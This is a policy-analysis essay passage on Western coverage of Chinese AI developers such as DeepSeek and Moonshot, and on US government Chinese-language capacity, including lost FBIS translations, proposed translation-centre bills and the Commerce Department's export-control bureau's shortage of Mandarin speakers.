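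The later record of the other start-ups is mixed. Meinhardt and colleagues list six leading ones besides DeepSeek, probably the six the interviewers had in mind: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. They reproduce a December 2025 ranking, based on users' votes, of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The top 25 included models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, but none from the other four. Several more came from the technology giant Alibaba and one from Meituan, a food delivery company. Someone who had followed only the seven start-ups would have missed Meituan.

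### Surprised again in 2026

DigiChina's assessment, published on 16 December 2025, was partly meant to correct the narrow focus on DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open-weight models, and profiled four model families, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 per cent. Meinhardt and colleagues also warn that companies can game rankings and that many test scores come from the developers themselves.

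Seven months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Associated Press reported that the model had taken the American technology industry "by surprise" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). The Verge's *America needs to stop getting shocked by Chinese AI* (2026) criticized the reaction as predictable. A lack of translations could not explain the surprise this time, because DigiChina had published a free English description of Moonshot's work.

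The surprise may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. O'Brien also quoted the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction. Share prices were already falling before the release. In *月之暗面带来“第三次冲击”* ("Moonshot brings a 'third shock'"), the Chinese columnist 象先志 (2026) wrote that K3 gave investors a new reason to sell. The columnist also pointed to rising oil prices and company results.

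Specialists had also disagreed about what Moonshot and its Chinese rivals could do. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that, a week before K3's release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder described K3 as about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, so SemiAnalysis was arguably still right. More translation would not have settled this disagreement, which was about how much computing power matters.

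### Fast coverage of an uncertain source

In mid-May 2026, DeepSeek held a four-hour online meeting for investors in its first funding round. In June, the Chinese outlet ChainCatcher described the meeting, and in late July what looked like minutes of it spread online. English coverage followed much faster than in 2024. Sinocism (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to translate a Chinese article on DeepSeek dated 23 July, and included the Chinese text alongside the translation. In August, ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* analysed the minutes in detail.

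According to the minutes, Liang expected revenue from business customers to reach hundreds of millions of dollars this year. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 processors. Liang said his larger competitors needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". His main aim was still artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. ChinaTalk noticed that AGI's dangers never came up in the four hours.

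If Liang made the remark about chips, it would matter a great deal to officials who enforce export controls. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Bloomberg's Fan and Li (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript and that DeepSeek had not responded to questions. Their unnamed sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. The next day, *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (新浪科技, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Sina Tech, quoted an unnamed DeepSeek insider who called the story about the leak and the funding round "not credible".

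The meeting almost certainly took place, since ChainCatcher wrote about it before the leak. Liang's reported anger suggests that at least some of the minutes are accurate, but it doesn't prove that any particular sentence is. ChinaTalk qualifies some details with "apparently" but doesn't discuss whether the minutes are genuine.

The 2024 interview was a much better source than the 2026 document. It had a named interviewer and editor, and ChinaTalk linked to the published Chinese text. English readers waited four months for it, compared with days or weeks for the 2026 document, but they could rely on it as a record of what Liang had told the press. Nobody outside the meeting could confirm the 2026 document. Arguments that English coverage is adequate tend to focus on how quickly material reaches English, and by that measure the 2026 document would look like progress.

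### Why mistakes survive translation

After about five years of translating Chinese writing on AI, Ding told Asterisk that Western observers still made several common mistakes. They overestimated Chinese models, assumed that Beijing directed everything, and thought that Chinese researchers didn't worry about the long-term risks of AI. He had disputed the idea of top-down control in a 2018 report. On risk, his newsletter had carried an essay by Zhou Zhihua, a leading computer scientist at Nanjing University, who argued that researchers should not even attempt strong AI, which is roughly equivalent to AGI.

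Some of Ding's views have aged badly. He said the most common mistake was to overestimate Chinese AI, but in January 2025 it became clear that people had underestimated it. He attributed China's lag partly to pressure on labs at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to make money. That may have been correct, and DeepSeek was an exception because High-Flyer didn't put it under that pressure. Someone who understood the Chinese industry well in 2023 could still have failed to expect DeepSeek.

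In a more recent example, Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to practical use. Similarly, a Brookings article says that Americans are preoccupied with a race to AGI, while most Chinese developers talk about it less, and it names Liang as one of the exceptions. His 2024 interview is ChinaTalk's best-known translation, so readers who take him as typical will be misled. In January 2025, Xu likewise advised people to pause before drawing wider conclusions from DeepSeek.

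The idea of a race comes more from American debates than from a shortage of Chinese documents. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, many people in Washington came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. That made it easy to assume that China was racing to build it too. Institutional Investor attributes the shock over DeepSeek partly to the belief that the American lead was insurmountable.

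Timing also mattered, because DeepSeek released V3 the day after Christmas and R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, when few people in Washington were thinking about Chinese start-ups. DeepSeek also kept some information secret in every language, and outsiders could still only guess how many chips it owned.

Newsletters can translate only a small part of what appears in Chinese, and English readers depend on their choices. Faster translation would do little to change that. An official who read the Chinese business press could have come across 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang's first interview, eighteen months before ChinaTalk introduced him to its readers.

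## Chinese-language capacity inside the US government

No public record shows how many American officials could have read Liang's interview in Chinese. The intelligence agencies employ translators but keep most of their output to themselves, and many officials who write and enforce AI policy work in other departments. The usual example of an agency with too few Chinese readers is BIS, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on AI chips. BIS probably does have too few, but the evidence is poor for critics' frequent claim that it had only one Mandarin speaker.

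### How the government's translations went out of reach

During the Cold War, the CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) translated news reports, speeches and official documents from the Communist bloc. Its Chinese work extended beyond military news to economic policy, scientific and technical reports, and even synopses of television programmes, as Cheng (2020) recalled in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*. Someone studying Chinese AI today needs a similarly wide range of material.

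From 1974 the public could read a broad selection of these translations, updated daily. Subscribers eventually got them through World News Connection, a paid service of the Commerce Department. The CIA ended public access on 31 December 2013, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time in *CIA Cuts Off Public Access to Its Translated News Reports*, though Greer and Ellison give the date as 2015 in The National Interest. By then FBIS had become the Open Source Center, which continued translating for the government.

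A CIA spokesman said that the feed was outdated and too expensive to modernise, and that anyone could now find foreign sources and machine translation online. The point about machine translation was weak in 2013, when automatic translations from Chinese were often barely readable, though it would be much stronger today. But FBIS also chose what was worth reading, which a translation program doesn't do.

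Access then narrowed inside the government as well. In June 2019 the intelligence agencies closed OpenSource.gov, the website for government staff, and moved its contents to classified or restricted networks that few people outside those agencies could use. Larry Wortzel, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said that anyone who worked on China without access to the classified network would "need to read Chinese". The commission asked Congress to reopen the site to all government employees and to share suitable material with universities.

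There are reasons for some secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Improved Access to Open Source Intelligence Urged* acknowledges that a foreign government may publish something sensitive by mistake, and that American officials can lose a temporary advantage by drawing attention to it. Copyright also limits what the government can republish. But these reasons apply to a small share of the material, and copyright is no reason to withhold a translated industrial plan from a Commerce Department official.

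### Attempts to build a public translation centre

In July 2021 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House proposed an Open Translation and Analysis Center. *Congressman Castro Introduces Bipartisan Bill* (2021), a press release from Democrat Joaquin Castro's office, described it as a federally funded research centre that would translate and analyse documents from China and other countries of strategic interest. Dawn reported that the sponsors modelled the centre on FBIS and asked for $80 million a year from fiscal 2022 to 2026. The bill did not become law.

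The commission took up the idea in November 2022, when the first recommendation in its annual report was to create a federally funded centre to translate important Chinese open-source material and keep it in a public collection. Greer and Ellison had already started the Center for Strategic Translation privately. They wrote in The National Interest that earlier proposals had made no progress and that a federal effort could take years.

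Castro tried again on 11 April 2024, with the Republican Mike Gallagher and, in the Senate, the Democrat Tammy Baldwin. This version is the most detailed. Under the *Open Translation Center Act* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, the Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence would each have appointed two members of the centre's five-person board, and the Register of Copyrights one. Serving officials could not have been members. The centre would have translated speeches, military journals, documents from state-owned companies and social media posts, published background on leaders, institutions and political vocabulary, and trained linguists. It would have used AI to speed up the work, but would have had to review each translation for accuracy before publishing it.

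The bill also included a way to avoid the copyright problem. If the centre decided not to publish a translation, it would share it free, if possible, with government employees, members of Congress and their staff. That would have restored much of the access that officials lost in 2019.

The sponsors wanted $85 million for the first year and $80 million for each of the next four. This was a large sum for the purpose, given that the whole budget of BIS was $191 million in fiscal 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. The $80 million figure also dates from 2021, before language models made a first draft almost free. The case for the centre has weakened less than the case for that budget, because a centre founded now could spend much less on translating documents and more on choosing and explaining them.

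The House referred the bill to its Foreign Affairs Committee on the day Castro introduced it. ProPublica's *H.R.7942* (2024) lists no later action, and AGORA marks the bill as defunct. Nobody appears to have revived it. In August 2026 a Chinese state news agency still counted only the 2021 and 2024 bills and described the money as not yet approved by Congress. The article, 中国新闻网's *他们申请用8000万美元“翻译中国”，却成了一场闹剧* (2026) ("They applied for $80 million to 'translate China', and it became a farce"), predicted that lobbyists and consultants would pocket most of the budget. It cited unnamed American media for its main figure, that more than 60 per cent of such funds end up as consulting and similar fees.

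In 2025 and 2026 Congress considered changes to how the intelligence agencies run their open-source work. The House included major reforms in its intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, but the final law left them out. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for that year doesn't mention a translation centre. In July 2026 the House committee approved a new bill with several open-source provisions, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). It would improve sharing between intelligence agencies and require the Director of National Intelligence to tell Congress how much they spend on open-source work and how many people do it. None of this would make translations available to the public, or necessarily to officials at Commerce.

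### BIS and its Mandarin speakers

When an American company asks to export a controlled chip to China, BIS has to judge who the buyer is and whether the chip might end up with the military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) found that American officers carried out an average of 55 on-site checks a year in China from 2016 to 2021, when there were roughly 4,000 active licences. Chinese authorities have to agree to each visit, and more than 100 days can pass between the request and the inspection. BIS therefore depends heavily on desk research by its staff.

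Much of that information is in Chinese. At the bureau's annual conference in 2024, a Commerce official said that the English websites of Chinese technology companies often highlight civilian uses of their products, while the Mandarin versions may show military ones. Export Compliance Daily's *Read Mandarin Versions of Chinese Customer Websites, US Officials Say* quotes the official as telling exporters that checking Mandarin sources is "probably the single most important thing to do" with a new customer.

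The best-known figure on BIS's own ability to take this advice comes from the House committee's report, first released in December 2023. A former BIS official told the committee's Republican staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin "during their tenure". The report doesn't give the official's name or dates of service, or define "proficient". The Foundation for American Innovation later restated this undated recollection as a count, writing that BIS had one in-house Mandarin speaker "as of last year", recently upgraded to two. It didn't make clear where the second came from.

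The committee was also building a case against BIS, which it accused of putting trade before security, but other evidence also suggests a shortage of Chinese-language skills. The report describes a severe lack of linguists and subject experts on China, and cites a CSIS finding that BIS analysts work mainly with Google searches and Excel. Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, told CyberScoop that a lack of Chinese-language skills can hinder investigations and additions to the Entity List. A senior Biden-era official said in a speech on the BIS website that about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts watched for illegal exports. Even if BIS had five Chinese readers rather than the one the former official remembered, they would have been a tiny part of that workforce.

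Hiring in the following years was not aimed at this problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that funded posts at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. But 104 of the 182 new posts went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, which is a separate job from export control. Enforcement grew from 171 posts to 247. The staff who review licences and write the rules went from 217 posts to 218, even though licence applications had roughly doubled in ten years. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, so it had no systematic way to work out how many Chinese readers it needed.

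*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation published by Transport Topics in April 2026, found that BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, since 2024. That fits the GAO's figures of 585 posts and 52 vacancies, which imply about 533 employees before the losses and roughly 430 after. Nearly a fifth of the licensing and rule-writing staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers, and an office that worked on controls against particular countries was empty. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and didn't want to change how they worked.

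The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for BIS, about two and a half times the number of staff who apparently remained in April (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). The posts include 290 more enforcement agents, 38 engineers and 40 officers posted abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended its record before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July and said that officials used to rubber-stamp licences (Kessler 2026, in *FY27 BIS Budget*). But in February the Commerce Department (2026) had told Congress that its enforcement resources were "spread thin".

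These are counts of jobs, so they don't show how many of the agents and engineers read Chinese. When the House committee released its report, it urged BIS to hire people with relevant language skills (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023)). No newer count of Mandarin speakers seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether BIS followed this advice, or whether its one or two known speakers were among those who left.

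Machine translation has made the shortage less damaging. An analyst with no Chinese can now read a company's Chinese website in seconds and notice that the company advertises to the armed forces. Finding the right company is harder, because different Chinese names can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so a search in English may turn up the wrong firm or miss the right one. The analyst may also need to know that a word translated as "target" might only mean "object". BIS needs enough staff who read Chinese to handle the doubtful applications, though probably not every application.

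### Does the rest of the government have the same problem?

BIS is a poor guide to the government as a whole because it is a small trade regulator built around engineers, lawyers and investigators. The State Department sets language requirements for many posts abroad and trains diplomats to meet them. The GAO's well-known figures on how many diplomats met those requirements date from 2017, too long ago to show the department's current capacity. The military's Defense Language Institute in California mainly teaches service members, and its graduates don't usually go on to review export licences.

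Parts of the military also study China from Chinese sources and publish some of the results. The Army's Foreign Military Studies Office has analysed foreign armed forces through their own publications for decades. Cheng's 2020 survey mentions a substantial group of China researchers at the Naval War College and a National Defense University database on the PLA's dealings with other armed forces. These groups study military affairs, so their work would be more useful to an official trying to understand PLA doctrine than to one looking into a start-up's chip supply.

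The largest capacity is probably in the intelligence agencies, and its size is secret. Baldwin said when she introduced the 2024 bill that the only well-funded organisations translating open-source material were in the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and that their work was not widely accessible to policymakers (Senator Tammy Baldwin's office's *Baldwin and Gallagher Push to Create Program to Boost Research into China*). She had reason to stress the problem because she was arguing for a new centre, but the closure of OpenSource.gov supports her. Congress may not know how many people do this work either, since the House committee demanded the number in 2026.

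The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review licence applications and vote on additions to the Entity List, and an intelligence representative sits on the committee that hears disputes over licences. Someone who reads Chinese at any of these agencies could catch what BIS missed. But the GAO found that BIS doesn't give the other departments ready access to everything it has on an application, because the information is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. And fewer than 1 per cent of the applications BIS processed in fiscal 2021 went to the dispute process.

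The complaint is therefore convincing about BIS but unproven for the government as a whole. The stronger criticism is that the government pays for translations and then puts them where many of the officials who need them can't access them.

### Can think tanks do the reading instead?

Translation and open-source research already close the language gap to some extent. The House committee's report on BIS cites CSET's finding that most of the PLA's AI suppliers were missing from American control and sanctions lists to argue that BIS restricts too few companies. Congressional staff could use this finding without knowing any Chinese. Commercial firms do similar work. According to the report, Kharon, a data company in Washington, said it had identified tens of thousands of Chinese entities that might meet the criteria for military end users. The committee recommended that BIS buy such databases.

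Lists of this kind suit outside research because they take months to compile and remain useful for years. Outside research is less suited to individual licence decisions. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 in an average of 38 days, and CSET often needs longer than that to translate one document. Outside researchers also can't see the applications, so they don't know which Chinese buyers BIS needs information about. Even the House committee, which has a legal right to licensing data, waited more than 18 months for its second batch.

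Think tanks choose their own subjects, within what donors will pay for. They have no obligation to translate a dull provincial notice that an official needs, and they can stop translating if they run short of money. Nvidia, whose chips BIS controls, is also one of CSET's smaller donors, which is a potential conflict of interest if BIS relies on CSET to read Chinese. There is no sign that Nvidia has bought favourable findings, since CSET researchers have argued for limiting Chinese access to advanced American chips.

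Outside groups also have to publish to be useful, and they can lose their sources by publishing. The House committee, like The Wall Street Journal's sources, blamed think-tank reports for the loss of access to Chinese databases. A government analyst can read the same records without disclosing it, and can compare a company's public claims with intercepted messages or other secret material that CSET will never see.

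In its 2025 *Recommendations*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an intelligence unit inside BIS, staffed partly by analysts from the intelligence agencies. If some of them read Chinese, BIS would gain language skills and access to classified translations without waiting for Congress to create a new institution. The unit's work would presumably stay secret, though, so it would not help congressional staff without clearances or researchers who want to check what BIS believes about a Chinese company.
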